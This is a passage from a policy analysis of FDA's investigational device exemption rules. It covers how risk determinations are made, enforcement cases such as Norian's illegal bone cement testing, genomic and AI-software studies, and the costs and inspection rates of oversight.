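The inspector found that the study had exposed people to avoidable risk, though FDA did not report that the gauze had injured anyone. The protocol excluded people with clotting problems, but 40 subjects had low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, or no platelet result from before the operation. Three subjects had not signed consent forms. The company's log showed 234 people receiving the gauze, although the study had assigned only 118 to it and the rest to a control group.

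The company's safety reporting also had a gap. An investigator marked two events in one patient as unanticipated adverse device effects on a paper form, but the electronic form apparently had nowhere to record that label, so the company did not evaluate them. It later reviewed the events and concluded that neither qualified, but it would have missed a qualifying event in the same way. The company's new written procedure then suggested that the reporting duty applied only to studies with an IDE application, and FDA pointed out that the duty also covers NSR studies.

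United Health Products (2025) announced in July that FDA would not allow its new IDE application until the company resolved the warning letter. In December, the company reported that FDA had evaluated its response, asked for more information and commented on its plan for another clinical study. FDA has since accepted an arrangement for that study and an outside firm to audit the company, according to *United Health Products Receives FDA Approval for Clinical Study Plan*. The company could have avoided much of this by applying for an IDE in 2018.

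### Norian and Synthes

Norian made bone cement, which surgeons use to treat fractures. Synthes wanted to sell it for compression fractures of the spine, which are painful and common in elderly people. FDA had cleared one version, Norian XR, with a label that warned against this use. The case did not involve a misreading of "potential for serious risk".

Norian already had evidence that the cement was dangerous. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), pilot studies showed that the cement reacted with human blood in a test tube and caused clots. Such clots lodged in the lungs of a pig. An IDE application would have had to include those results.

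According to court documents quoted in *Synthes Admits Guilt in Illegal Off-Label Bone Cement Testing*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, Synthes executives decided instead to have a few sites perform 60 to 80 procedures and then "help them publish their clinical results". The company trained about 50 spine surgeons to use the cement. In 2003 it paid for surgeons to travel to San Diego and Charlotte, North Carolina, where they heard presentations and practiced injecting the cement into cadaver vertebrae.

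The company had organized the operations to find out how well the cement worked and to produce publishable results. That made them a clinical study, and a study of this use needed FDA's approval. The company could conceal this because a doctor may generally treat a patient with a cleared device for a purpose not on its label, so each operation could pass for one surgeon's choice about one patient.

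Executives therefore judged the risk themselves, and a review board cannot catch a sponsor that never submits its work as a study. The executives had the clotting results but also had a commercial reason to discount them. The judge said they wanted to beat competitors to market without the lengthy process of FDA approval, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

The company stopped marketing the cement for the spine only after three patients had died on the operating table, the last of them in January 2004. It did not recall the product, because a recall would have required it to tell FDA about the deaths. It made false statements to FDA during an inspection in May and June 2004. The criminal charges did not require proof that the cement had caused the deaths, though the pig experiment had shown how it could.

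Norian and Synthes signed plea agreements in October 2010 (U.S. Department of Justice, *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty*, 2010). Norian pleaded guilty to felony conspiracy to impede FDA's work and to 110 misdemeanor counts of shipping adulterated and misbranded cement. Synthes pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor and agreed to sell Norian's assets. MedCity News (2010) reported that the fines totaled $22.5 million.

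Four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor. In November 2011, Judge Legrome Davis sentenced two of them to nine months in prison and a third to five months, and fined each of the three $100,000. The fourth also went to prison, according to JD Supra. WHYY's *Execs head to jail for flouting corporate responsibility* reports that at one hearing the judge rated the wrongfulness of the conduct "11 on a scale of 10".

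Gould (2011), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, objected that the government had not proved the executives' criminal intent and that they had not admitted any. They denied knowing that the conduct they oversaw was illegal. They pleaded guilty under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, which allows a senior manager to be convicted because of the position he held when the company broke the law. On the day of the sentencing, however, the Justice Department had said the court found that the executives knew about the experiments and took part in them.

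Gould's point bears on whether the prison terms were fair, but it does not make the case an honest mistake about risk. Norian itself admitted to a conspiracy, which requires intent, and a company that believed its study was NSR would not have needed to lie to inspectors about it.

### Warning letters and other penalties

Most sponsors who break the IDE rules face consequences far milder than prison. FDA usually responds publicly to serious violations with a warning letter, in which it lists the violations and demands a written plan for correcting them, normally due within 15 working days. The letter carries no fine, but the agency can follow up with stronger action.

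Few of these letters concern device studies. In *US FDA CDRH Warning Letters*, Fitzgerald (2026) identified violations of the rules for investigational devices as the apparent main issue in none of the device letters from 2023, one from 2024 and one from 2025. Fitzgerald counted 54 device letters for 2025 as of January 2026. By late February, Covington & Burling's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) had counted 59, up from 45 in 2024. Most of the letters were about marketed products, and quality-system violations were the most common allegation.

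A missing IDE is only one of several complaints in FDA's letters about studies. FDA's *Nobles Medical Technology II, Inc* (2024) concerns a significant-risk study of a heart device, and the study had an IDE. FDA's *ExThera Medical Corporation* (2026) concerns a blood filter in two approved studies. ExThera had shipped filters to a hospital for a patient outside those studies without the FDA approval it needed, though it said the hospital did not use them. It also could not show inspectors that it had verified patients' consent. Its chief medical officer had told a conference that the filter was approved in the United States for COVID-19, but FDA had not approved it for any use.

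In July 2024, well before the inspection, FDA was reviewing a change to one of the studies and asked ExThera to remove statements about safety and effectiveness from its website. Inspectors could also compare the shipping log with the approved plans, which FDA would not have had for an NSR study.

Letters to review boards are even less informative about risk determinations. FDA's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology MIT* (2024) followed a remote assessment of the university's board that covered the rules on IDEs, consent and review boards. FDA cited the board for consent forms that left out required information and for minutes in which the vote count did not match the number of members present. The agency had noted the same or similar problems there in 2002 and 2012. It did not cite a missing or mistaken risk determination.

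The pattern was similar at the 17 boards where FDA recorded observations in fiscal 2024. The agency grouped the problems under missing written procedures, operational deficiencies, poor minutes and poor records. None of these categories was specifically about device risk.

The penalties in the three cases rose with the dishonesty involved. Duke's board misjudged the risk, and FDA did not punish the university. United Health Products altered documents and lost both time and the benefit of its study. Norian lied after three deaths and stopped being a Synthes business. Treating honest mistakes gently makes sense because sponsors who fear punishment will be slower to ask FDA about their doubts. But this leniency also means that a sponsor with a plausible argument for NSR status risks little by making it.

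### How the cases came to light

In each case something unusual exposed the failure. Duke expanded its trial to hospitals with a different review board, and outside statisticians were already challenging the trial's science. United Health Products applied to market its gauze. Norian's patients died suddenly during surgery, where such deaths are hard to overlook. A study could be just as badly misclassified without anyone finding out if it stayed at one hospital, caused injuries that resembled the patients' illness and never led to a marketing application.

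This filter also affects which kinds of failure people hear about. Prosecutors and FDA have strong reasons to publicize deceit and deaths, but much less reason to publicize a board's debatable decision about a catheter. Among missed approvals, ordinary misjudgments like Duke's may therefore be far more common than deception, even though two of these three cases involve deception.

The cases show how the safeguards fail. In one, a board excluded a risk that the device itself created. In another, a board accepted a sponsor's account of FDA's opinion. In a third, Norian disguised a study as ordinary practice. Better instructions might have prevented the first failure, and direct contact with FDA might have prevented the second, but neither would have stopped Norian.

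The known cases are nearly useless for estimating how often studies that need FDA approval go without it. If *K* cases are known and a fraction *d* of all such cases becomes public, the true number is about *K*/*d*. Three known cases would imply a total of about six if half become public, but about 300 if only one in a hundred does. The cases don't indicate which figure is closer, and more news stories would not help much, since they too would cover only cases that became public. Estimating the rate would require drawing a random sample of nonsignificant-risk (NSR) studies, including those that ended without publicity, and reassessing their risk.

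## Genomic tests, portable scanners, brain implants and AI software

Researchers and lawyers who work with the IDE rules have written about them, mostly describing studies that involved no deception or scandal. These accounts are most useful on new technology and on devices that harm people indirectly, by giving a wrong result, because FDA's lists of examples from 2006 offer little help with either. Most of the writers have a stake in how the rules are applied, so their facts are usually more reliable than their judgments. Scientists want their projects to start on time, law firms sell advice to companies that FDA regulates, and commercial review boards sell reviews.

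### Four projects that sequenced children's DNA

In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded four projects, under a program called NSIGHT, to find out what sequencing a newborn's DNA could add to the usual screening tests. Soon after NIH announced the awards, FDA told the lead investigators to submit descriptions of their studies, before their review boards had considered the studies. The investigators describe this in *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* (Milko, Chen and colleagues, 2019) and write that, to their knowledge, FDA had never before applied the IDE rules to NIH-funded clinical genomic research.

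This reversed the usual order of sponsor, board and then FDA. FDA had the power to decide, but its guidance described these early submissions as voluntary, so the investigators had reason to be surprised.

| Project | Whose DNA | What FDA questioned | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's Mercy Hospital, Kansas City | Severely ill infants | Amount of blood drawn; telling doctors a result before a second method confirmed it | Explained that they would do this only in life-threatening cases | NSR, May 2014 |
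| NBSeq, San Francisco | Children with immune disorders | How a laboratory would confirm findings about drug response | Dropped those findings in April 2015 | Exempt |
| BabySeq, Boston and Houston | Healthy and sick newborns | Unapproved confirmation methods; thousands of genes with unforeseeable consequences | Reported fewer kinds of result and changed the method | NSR, February 2015 |
| NC NEXUS, North Carolina | Healthy children and children with a diagnosed condition | Parents' option to learn about diseases of adulthood; lack of validation | Filed a full application | SR, August 2014 |

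Milko and colleagues call the final San Francisco study exempt in one place and NSR in another, which suggests that these categories are hard to apply even for people who have spent a year on them.

FDA gave the investigators no written criteria, so they inferred four from the agency's decisions: how the laboratory confirmed a result, how the family learned of it, whether the child was already ill, and what kind of disease the result concerned.

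### How a test result can be a serious risk

Taking a little blood from a baby is nearly harmless, but acting on a wrong test result can be dangerous. A false positive may lead doctors to treat a healthy child, and a false negative may lead them to stop looking for a disease the child has. Duke's review board overlooked this risk in the university's chemotherapy trials.

FDA seems to have considered results for healthy newborns riskier than results for sick ones. There is a good statistical reason for this, whether or not it was FDA's. Suppose a test finds every child who has a disease and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those who do not. Among 10,000 healthy-looking newborns, of whom 10 have the disease, it will flag those 10 and about 10 others, so half of the alarms are false. Among 10,000 infants in intensive care, of whom 2,000 have a genetic disease, it will flag the 2,000 and only about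 eight others. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but a positive result means much less in the healthy one. (These numbers are invented.)

To help catch laboratory errors, BabySeq agreed to confirm every finding with Sanger sequencing, an older technique that FDA accepted as the standard. This confirms only that the child has the genetic variant, not that the variant will make the child ill. BabySeq therefore also agreed to report only genes with strong or definitive evidence of causing disease in childhood.

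Even a correct test result can do harm. FDA's main concern about NC NEXUS was that parents could choose to learn that their child had a variant linked to an adult-onset disease, when the child had no say and might have preferred not to know. The definition of significant risk covers a subject's "welfare" as well as health and safety, so it can include this kind of harm.

The investigators observed that FDA focused on the nature of a possible harm and not on its likelihood. The studies were small and the diseases rare, so very few families would have received a troubling result, but this did not persuade FDA. Its approach fits the 2006 guidance. Because there is no probability threshold, a researcher cannot avoid the SR category by pointing out that the harm will probably happen to nobody in the study.

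The Kansas City decision is harder to reconcile with the guidance. The researchers argued that waiting one or two weeks for confirmation could do a dying infant more harm than a false positive, and described a case in which an early result had probably saved a life. FDA then classified the study as NSR. If that argument persuaded the agency, it weighed the test's benefit when determining risk, which it tells review boards not to do.

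### What the review cost the researchers

Milko and colleagues report that FDA's involvement delayed the projects by an average of 10 months, though they give a figure of about 12 elsewhere in the same article. The delays varied widely. Kansas City submitted its description in March 2014 and had FDA's answer by May 8. NC NEXUS submitted in January 2014 and could not enroll anyone until FDA approved its application in December 2015.

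FDA was responsible for only part of that wait. The agency has 30 days to act on a full application, so preparing the application and answering questions about it must have taken most of the 16 months after the SR finding. The team needed some of the material anyway, including consent forms and an online guide to help parents decide. BabySeq waited a year for its NSR finding, but seven months of that passed between FDA's first response and the team's revised plan. Still, NIH grants usually last four or five years, so a year's delay takes up a large share of the funding period. BabySeq enrolled 316 newborns instead of the planned 480, and its investigators blame the delay for part of the shortfall.

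The complaint about mismatch seems stronger, judging by the details. NC NEXUS was mainly a study of how parents make decisions, and nobody planned to sell the test. FDA still asked how the team would establish that a negative result was truly negative. There was no better test of the whole exome (the parts of the DNA that code for proteins) to compare it with, and measuring the test's performance was one of the study's aims. FDA eventually accepted that a proper answer would require a much larger study.

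One of FDA's restrictions also backfired. The BabySeq team had agreed not to report adult-onset diseases, but then found that an infant had inherited a variant linked to adult-onset cancer from the mother, who might well have been at risk herself. The team had to urgently amend its protocol and notify FDA.

The investigators considered the boards' ordinary protections "ample and sufficient". Yet the Kansas City team found FDA's review more rigorous than it was used to, and its board found the NSR decision helpful with a very unusual protocol. BabySeq's researchers had thought their test was exempt from device regulation, so FDA would probably never have seen their study if it hadn't intervened. Because FDA acted first, it is unknown what the boards would have decided on their own. The article also gives no evidence on whether the changes prevented harm to any family.

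### A faster answer for cancer trials

Companies often develop a cancer drug together with a test that identifies the patients the drug should help. As AgencyIQ's *How the FDA’s new LDT regulation could affect drug development* explains, FDA treats the test as an investigational device if it guides patients' treatment and the trial yields evidence about the test as well as the drug.

Under FDA's *Investigational In Vitro Diagnostics in Oncology Trials* (2019), these companies can describe the test in their application to begin the drug trial instead of making a separate request. FDA's drug or biologics reviewers consult the agency's device reviewers and decide whether the test is SR, NSR or exempt within the 30 days allowed for the drug application. The target for a separate request is 90 days. If the test is SR, the company must still file an IDE application.

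The company has to explain how the trial will use the results, but usually not how accurate the test is, because a wrong result that leads patients to give up an effective treatment could seriously harm them even if the test is rarely wrong. FDA also recommends that the consent form explain what could happen to a patient whose result is wrong.

The shortcut covers only cancer drugs and only new applications, so a company cannot use it for a test added to a trial later. It also excludes trials in which patients need a risky biopsy just for the test. FDA can decide quickly because the company has to apply to it for the drug anyway. Trials exempt from the drug application do not qualify for the shortcut, so a team comparing ways to choose among standard drugs, as Duke's did, might never go through it.

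### The 2025 ruling on laboratory tests

Hospitals and commercial laboratories design many tests that they run in-house rather than sell as kits. FDA had long maintained that these laboratory-developed tests were devices, but it generally did not enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out this leniency. Laboratories would have had to comply with the IDE rules in part 812 two years after the rule's publication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025).

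On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) summarizes the court's reasoning that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform. The instruments and materials they use are still devices, and so are test kits that a laboratory sells. Levenson's *District court strikes down the FDA's final laboratory developed tests rule* (2025) reported that the government did not appeal.

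Part 812 governs studies of devices, so if a test is not a device, it seems that a study of it cannot be a significant-risk device study, however much harm a wrong result could do. The BabySeq team made much the same argument in 2014, and FDA rejected it.

In practice the position is less clear. The judge set aside the rule but denied the plaintiffs' other requests, including an order forbidding FDA to regulate laboratory testing services as devices. FDA does not appear to have explained publicly what the ruling means for studies. A laboratory's test may also depend on an experimental instrument or program that is itself a device. Ropes & Gray think the ruling casts doubt on FDA's authority over tests that guide the use of a drug. Jeff Gibbs, a lawyer whom Levenson interviewed, suggested that FDA might put its questions to the drug's sponsor instead. Arnold & Porter also mention this approach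 in *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), but expect FDA to be reluctant to use it.

Some laboratories may continue to apply part 812 to their own tests. Discovery Laboratory Services, which works almost exclusively for clinical trials, says it does not treat its tests as exempt because its data end up in applications to FDA. The company is reassuring its customers, but it does have an incentive to comply, since drug companies do not want FDA to question their data years later. An academic team that only wants to publish does not have this incentive.

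Another federal program still inspects clinical laboratories, generally every two years and after they have begun testing. It checks whether a laboratory accurately measures what it claims to measure, but not whether the result has the medical meaning doctors give it. FDA raised that second question when it pressed BabySeq on the evidence linking genes to diseases. A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would confirm that these tests are not devices and expand the laboratory program's requirements on validity.

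### Brain scanners outside hospitals

The newborn-sequencing teams complained that FDA had sought them out. Evans (2024), in *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*, worries by contrast that nobody will seek out some researchers who use portable MRI.

Portable MRI scanners use magnetic fields of less than one tesla, compared with 1.5 or more in a standard hospital machine. In 2023 one cost about $250,000. Researchers can take them to schools, shops or sports arenas, and hobbyists can build their own from open-source plans. FDA considers scanning adults SR if the field exceeds 8 tesla. Evans calls it "completely erroneous" to infer from this that any study with a portable scanner is NSR, because FDA's limit concerns only how the machine operates. Evans illustrates this with tampons, which are on FDA's NSR list, by imagining a researcher who pushes them far up volunteers'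 noses to collect secretions.

A scanner with a weak magnetic field can still be physically dangerous. FDA staff warn in *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems* (Krainak, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) that no MRI system is automatically safe for people with implants. Manufacturers have mostly tested implants at 1.5 and 3 tesla, and implants do not always heat less in a weaker field. A marketing department that uses a scanner may not have staff who know to ask about pacemakers, as a hospital does.

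The larger risk is again a wrong or damaging answer. Evans reads the IDE rules as not applying to research that merely uses a scanner as a tool, unless the study in effect tests the scanner for a new medical purpose or uses it in a way that poses a significant risk. An artist who makes a collage of brain images needs no IDE, and neither do psychologists who compare brain structure with taste in clothes, provided the scanning itself is safe. But an education researcher who uses scans to help assess children's learning disabilities is making a medical judgment with a device that FDA has not cleared for that purpose. That study could need an IDE, particularly if the researcher tells families the results or uses them to decide which help each child gets. Evans also thinks a review board could count the harm of labeling a child "small-brained" as part of the study's risk.

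These distinctions can be difficult even for an experienced board, and some of these researchers will not have a board. The general federal rules on human research apply mostly to federally funded projects and institutions that have agreed to follow them. Part 812 applies to anyone, but a sponsor has to know that it exists before making a risk determination. If an amateur scans neighbors in a garage, FDA is unlikely to hear of it. The agency would need a warrant to inspect the garage, and the inspection would cost as much as one at a factory that makes hundreds of scanners.

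So far this is mostly a concern about the future. Evans found portable scanners used mainly for ordinary care and conventional medical research, and expects their price to deter most amateurs for now. Evans does not report any injuries in unreviewed studies.

Complaints that the rules cover too much and that they cover too little can both be right. The definition of significant risk is so broad that FDA can find a significant-risk study almost anywhere it looks closely at people acting on test results. But it looks mainly where someone has drawn its attention. NIH announced the sequencing grants publicly, and the investigators worked at large hospitals and universities that would answer FDA's letters. A narrower definition would have helped those investigators but would not have affected work done in the garage.

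### Brain implants, where everyone agrees on the risk

An implanted brain-computer interface clearly poses a significant risk. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain so that, for example, a paralyzed person can control a computer or a robotic arm. The operation can cause bleeding, infection, seizures or a stroke, and the implant may later move, break down or stop working.

FDA therefore reviews these studies before they start. According to *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025), the agency examines the device's design and materials, laboratory and animal test results, the choice of patients, the study's outcome measures, protection against hacking, and whether patients can use the equipment safely.

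They still see large gaps, mainly in what happens after a trial ends, and would like long-term follow-up of the kind FDA requires for gene transfer, where it lasts 15 years. A participant may have to keep a switched-off device in the brain, which can rule out future MRI scans, or have another operation to remove it. If the company closes, there may be nobody left to maintain an implant the participant has come to depend on.

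Other harms are hard to describe in an application. Some implants may alter a person's mood, personality or sense of being in control. An attacker might also steal data from a wireless implant or use it to interfere with the brain, though Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are still theoretical and that a board can hardly estimate the risk. Boards see few of these studies and have trouble finding neurosurgeons who know the technology, and most have no members with expertise in computer security.

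Some of the authors work for WCG, the commercial review company whose board received the altered documents in the surgical gauze case. They recommend specialized training and guidelines for boards, which would suit a large commercial firm. But they also admit weaknesses in their own industry, and those admissions deserve more trust than the recommendations.

Even a correct significant-risk (SR) finding does not settle who will look after the participant ten years later, and the Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) rules were not designed mainly to address that question.

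### Software that advises doctors

AI software for medicine has the same indirect risk as a genomic test, and it can change during the study. Whether a program is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. According to Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software*, a program can be a device when it interprets clinical data, sorts patients by risk, makes recommendations for individuals or automates work that clinicians normally do. It can be a device even if the laboratory test that supplies the data is outside FDA's control. Congress has excluded software that meets certain criteria. The 2025 ruling added some uncertainty because the judge stressed that devices are physical things and software is not. The Congressional Research Service lists the ruling's effect on medical software as an open question.

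If an AI program is a device, whether a study of it poses significant risk depends mostly on how the study uses its output. One hypothetical example is a program that reads hospital records and warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

| What happens to the warnings | Likely status of the study |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers store them and compare them with the patients' outcomes later | Exempt, or NSR |
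| Doctors see them, but every patient gets the established tests whatever the program shows | Possibly exempt, otherwise probably NSR |
| Doctors use them to decide whom to test or treat | Probably SR |

The words "every patient" matter in the second design because the exemption depends on doctors confirming each diagnosis, including when the program gives no warning. A sponsor may mistakenly plan to check only the warnings, which would leave out any infected patient the program misses. If doctors come to rely on the absence of a warning, they may not order the test that would have revealed the infection.

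For the third design, the sponsor will probably argue that the program can do little harm because a doctor always makes the final decision. The sequencing projects are the best available guide to how FDA might respond. Their teams included genetic counselors and specialist physicians to explain each result to the family. FDA told them that counseling reduced the risk but was not enough on its own to make a study NSR. That seems right for software too, because a doctor can overrule a warning that looks absurd but is much less likely to catch an error that looks plausible. Krainak and colleagues give an example from MRI, where some scanners use AI to construct the image. A program that has learned only from healthy people's scans may fail to reproduce signs of disease, leaving the doctor with a normal-looking image and no reason to question it.

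An update can make an earlier risk determination obsolete, and in an NSR study only the board reviews the update. The Kansas City project, an NSR study, moved to San Diego in 2016 with a different laboratory and modified software and hardware. The researchers asked FDA anyway whether they needed a new review, and FDA said no because the risk had not materially changed. NC NEXUS, as an SR study, had to file detailed supplements for changes such as a new way of preparing DNA for sequencing. Milko and colleagues complained that a single assessment at the start is a poor fit for this kind of research. The standard sequencing machine went through several generations during their grants, and AI models can change much faster.

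FDA encourages manufacturers of marketed products to agree in advance on a plan that lists the changes they expect to make to an algorithm and how they will test each one. The sponsor of a study could write a similar plan into its protocol. The board would approve the plan once, and the sponsor would return only for changes outside it, such as showing doctors warnings that the study had previously kept hidden. Without such a plan, the sponsor alone decides which updates to report, and many small updates could add up to a program that the board never assessed.

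Some developers also compare versions of an algorithm while clinicians are using it, which Hogan Lovells singles out as especially risky. A company that gives half of its hospitals a new version, to see whether it predicts sepsis better than the old one, is gathering evidence of effectiveness on patients, which looks very much like a device study. But its engineers may see it as an ordinary software test, in which case nobody will write a protocol or ask a review board whether the risk is significant.

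## Counts of applications, determinations and inspections

FDA publishes an estimate, to the hour, of the work that goes into an IDE application. It has no estimate of how many NSR studies begin each year or how many of them boards have misjudged. The work saved by delegating risk determinations to boards is therefore fairly easy to estimate, at least per study, but any estimate of the risks missed is mostly guesswork.

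### What an application costs

FDA needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget for the paperwork its IDE rules impose, and in February 2026 it invited comments on renewing that clearance. FDA's supporting statement, *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs)*, estimates that sponsors will submit 288 applications a year and spend 80 hours on each. That is about a quarter more applications than the 229 estimated in an October 2022 Federal Register notice, which also estimated 80 hours for each.

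FDA values a regulatory specialist's time at $176 an hour, including overhead, so 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person, is worth about $14,000. An average that includes experienced device companies may not describe a first-time academic applicant such as NC NEXUS, which needed most of 16 months.

FDA expects sponsors to submit 4,120 supplements a year after approval, at six hours each. Together, these take sponsors slightly more time than the applications do. Processing and reviewing IDE submissions takes 87 full-time government staff and costs $31.5 million a year. If submissions arrive at a steady rate, that comes to about $109,000 for each new application, including the supplements that follow it.

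The only entry for NSR studies in FDA's table is for reports to third parties, and it lists one report a year, taking six hours. FDA doesn't explain the entry. It is probably a placeholder, because FDA also expects exactly one waiver request each year, and it is clearly not a count of studies.

### Why nobody can calculate the error rate

Under the U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements*, FDA must report how many IDE applications it receives each year, including for each review division. A nonsignificant-risk (NSR) study involves no application, so the count excludes it. Figures on voluntary requests for risk determinations would not show the number of NSR studies either.

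Review boards know which NSR studies they have approved, and they already fill in a federal form when they renew their registration with HHS, at least every three years. But the form has no separate count of NSR device studies. According to GAO's 2023 review of how the government oversees boards, they report the approximate numbers of all their active studies, those that HHS supports, and those that involve FDA-regulated products.

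One more question on the form would produce a rough count that would need checking. GAO found 96 organizations that had entered identical numbers for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. Officials at one organization with eight boards said they had added up the studies of all eight and entered the total for every board, which overstated the organization's studies eightfold. A device study at ten hospitals, each with its own board, would also appear ten times.

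A count would still not show how many NSR findings were wrong, but the boards' lists would be a good source for a random sample to reassess. The sample need not be large. If 48 of 200 sampled findings (24%) were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 18% and 30%.

Such an audit looks affordable. FDA's staff costs average about $7,000 per application or supplement, so 200 reassessments at that rate would cost about $1.4 million, less than 5% of what the agency spends on IDE submissions in a year. This estimate is rough because a supplement may take much less time to review than a protocol the reviewer has never seen. Without such an audit, nobody can say whether FDA's old finding that nearly a quarter of NSR determinations were wrong is still roughly accurate.

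### What delegation saves

The best reason to delegate is that FDA's reviewers have limited time. The table below illustrates what would happen if sponsors had to file a full application for every study that is now NSR. The number of these studies is invented. The last column assumes that a short notice would take six hours, as FDA assumes for its one NSR report, and the other columns use FDA's current figures for each IDE application.

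| NSR studies a year | Sponsors' hours on full applications | Extra FDA staff | Sponsors' hours on short notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 24,000 | 91 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 302 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 240,000 | 906 | 18,000 |

The staff numbers are probably too high, because a study of a daily-wear contact lens should need less attention than one of a heart valve. But if 1,000 extra studies arrived and FDA hired nobody, reviewers would have less than a quarter of their current time for each study. Patients in trials of brain implants would then be less safe, because reviewers would be spending some of their time on devices such as dental scalers.

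Applying for an IDE also delays a study, which matters more for short studies than for long ones. FDA's *Determination of Regulatory Review Period for Purposes of Patent Extension* (2026) gives the dates for Wrapsody, a device for dialysis patients with narrowed or blocked blood vessels. Its maker spent 1,462 days in the testing phase after the IDE took effect, and FDA then took 177 days to approve the device for sale. The 30 days FDA has to act on an IDE application would add only about 2% to a testing phase of that length. For a short academic study, a month's wait and two weeks of paperwork are a much larger share of the project.

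The stakes in most NSR studies also seem low. FDA's examples are mostly familiar devices, and even when a board misjudges a study, the patients usually come to no harm. Whether universal review would be worth the money depends on two unknown quantities. Let *q* be the share of NSR studies that are really SR, and let *r* be the share of those in which FDA's review would prevent a serious injury. Reviewing *N* studies then prevents

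*N* × *q* × *r*

injuries, assuming at most one per study. For 1,000 studies, with FDA's old figure of about 0.24 for *q* and an invented 0.01 for *r*, that is 2.4 injuries. At present rates the reviews would cost sponsors and FDA about $139 million, or $58 million for each injury prevented. If *r* were 0.1, the cost would fall to about $5.8 million. Reasonable people could reject the first bargain and accept the second, and there is no good evidence about which is closer to the truth.

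These are strong reasons not to require a full application for every study, but much weaker reasons not to require a notice, which FDA proposed in 1978 and dropped in 1980. For 1,000 studies, notices would take sponsors 6,000 hours, compared with 80,000 for full applications. FDA could read a random sample of the notices and ask for more information about the doubtful ones. It would also have a list of NSR studies, which it now lacks.

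A notice would have drawbacks. A sponsor that overlooks a hazard in its explanation to the board would overlook it in the notice too, and boards might review studies less carefully if they assumed that FDA was reading everything. Some would also object that any new filing burdens researchers whom Congress wanted to leave free. FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions Reports and Records* describes the rules as allowing investigators "maximum" freedom, but the statute's word is "optimum", which leaves more room to require a form that takes six hours to complete.

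### How often federal inspectors visit a board

If FDA does not see NSR studies, it checks the boards' judgment mainly by inspecting the boards. About 1,800 organizations run the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States. Both FDA and the HHS Office for Human Research Protections inspect them. The HHS office oversees research that HHS conducts or pays for, so a privately funded device study normally falls only under FDA's oversight.

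GAO counted the inspections that each agency completed from fiscal year 2010 to 2021. These are the figures for selected years:

| Fiscal year | FDA, routine | FDA, for cause | HHS office, routine | HHS office, for cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 175 | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 118 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 2018 | 131 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 98 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

FDA averaged 133 inspections a year over the whole period, enough to reach about 13% of the organizations it oversees, but the annual number declined. FDA attributed the very low numbers in 2020 and 2021 to pandemic travel restrictions, but it had already changed its method in 2019 to make fewer visits, each covering a wider range of studies. The HHS office told GAO that it aims for three or four routine inspections a year, but it completed only two in the four years from 2018 to 2021. It had about 21 staff,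 three or four of whom worked on compliance.

On each visit, FDA inspectors examine up to three studies, along with the board's procedures, membership and up to a year of minutes. They made 96 inspections in fiscal 2024, so they examined at most 288 studies that year. These included drug and biologic studies as well as device studies, and inspectors look mainly at whether the board followed the rules. The chance that an inspector will review a particular NSR study in a given year and notice that the board misjudged its risk must be very small.

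Only 4% of FDA's inspections over the 12 years led to its most serious finding, which means the agency takes or recommends regulatory action. The share was 7% for independent boards and 10% for boards at private organizations such as research foundations. When FDA sent warning letters or imposed restrictions, the most common problems were poor minutes and missing written procedures. FDA ordered eight boards to take steps such as halting new approvals or suspending enrollment.

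The HHS office found that the board had broken at least one rule in 52% of its inspections that did not begin with a complaint. That figure is not directly comparable with FDA's 4%, which leaves out violations that FDA considered too minor for regulatory action. The HHS office also sends eight to ten people, reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet. Some of the gap may well come from this closer scrutiny, in which case FDA's clean inspections would be weaker evidence of good review than they seem.

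### What has happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO made four recommendations in 2023, and HHS agreed with all of them. The latest updates on GAO's website date from December 2025:

| Recommendation | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The HHS office should make the boards' study counts accurate | Partly addressed |
| The HHS office should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards | Open |
| FDA should do the same | Partly addressed |
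| Both agencies should bring experts together on how to measure boards' effectiveness, and adopt suitable measures | Closed as implemented |

The HHS office blamed staff cuts for slow progress on the first two. FDA made more progress on the third. In May 2024 it calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it could conduct. It also found that independent boards reviewed roughly half of all FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection.

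FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no timetable for the others. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors, because a visit to a large commercial board covers far more studies than a visit to a small hospital. The plan suits NSR studies less well. A board that rarely sees devices may be more likely to misjudge one, and the board that misjudged the Duke chemotherapy trials belonged to a university. It is also unclear whether commercial boards dominate device research as they do drug research, because the federal data that GAO used to compare types of board cover only drugs and biologics.

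FDA had resisted an earlier draft of the third recommendation, which would have set a minimum number of inspections. Its officials argued that a quota would take inspectors away from investigators and sponsors. Their concern was reasonable, since a visit to a sponsor uncovered the altered minutes in the surgical gauze case.

### The objection that nobody measures effectiveness

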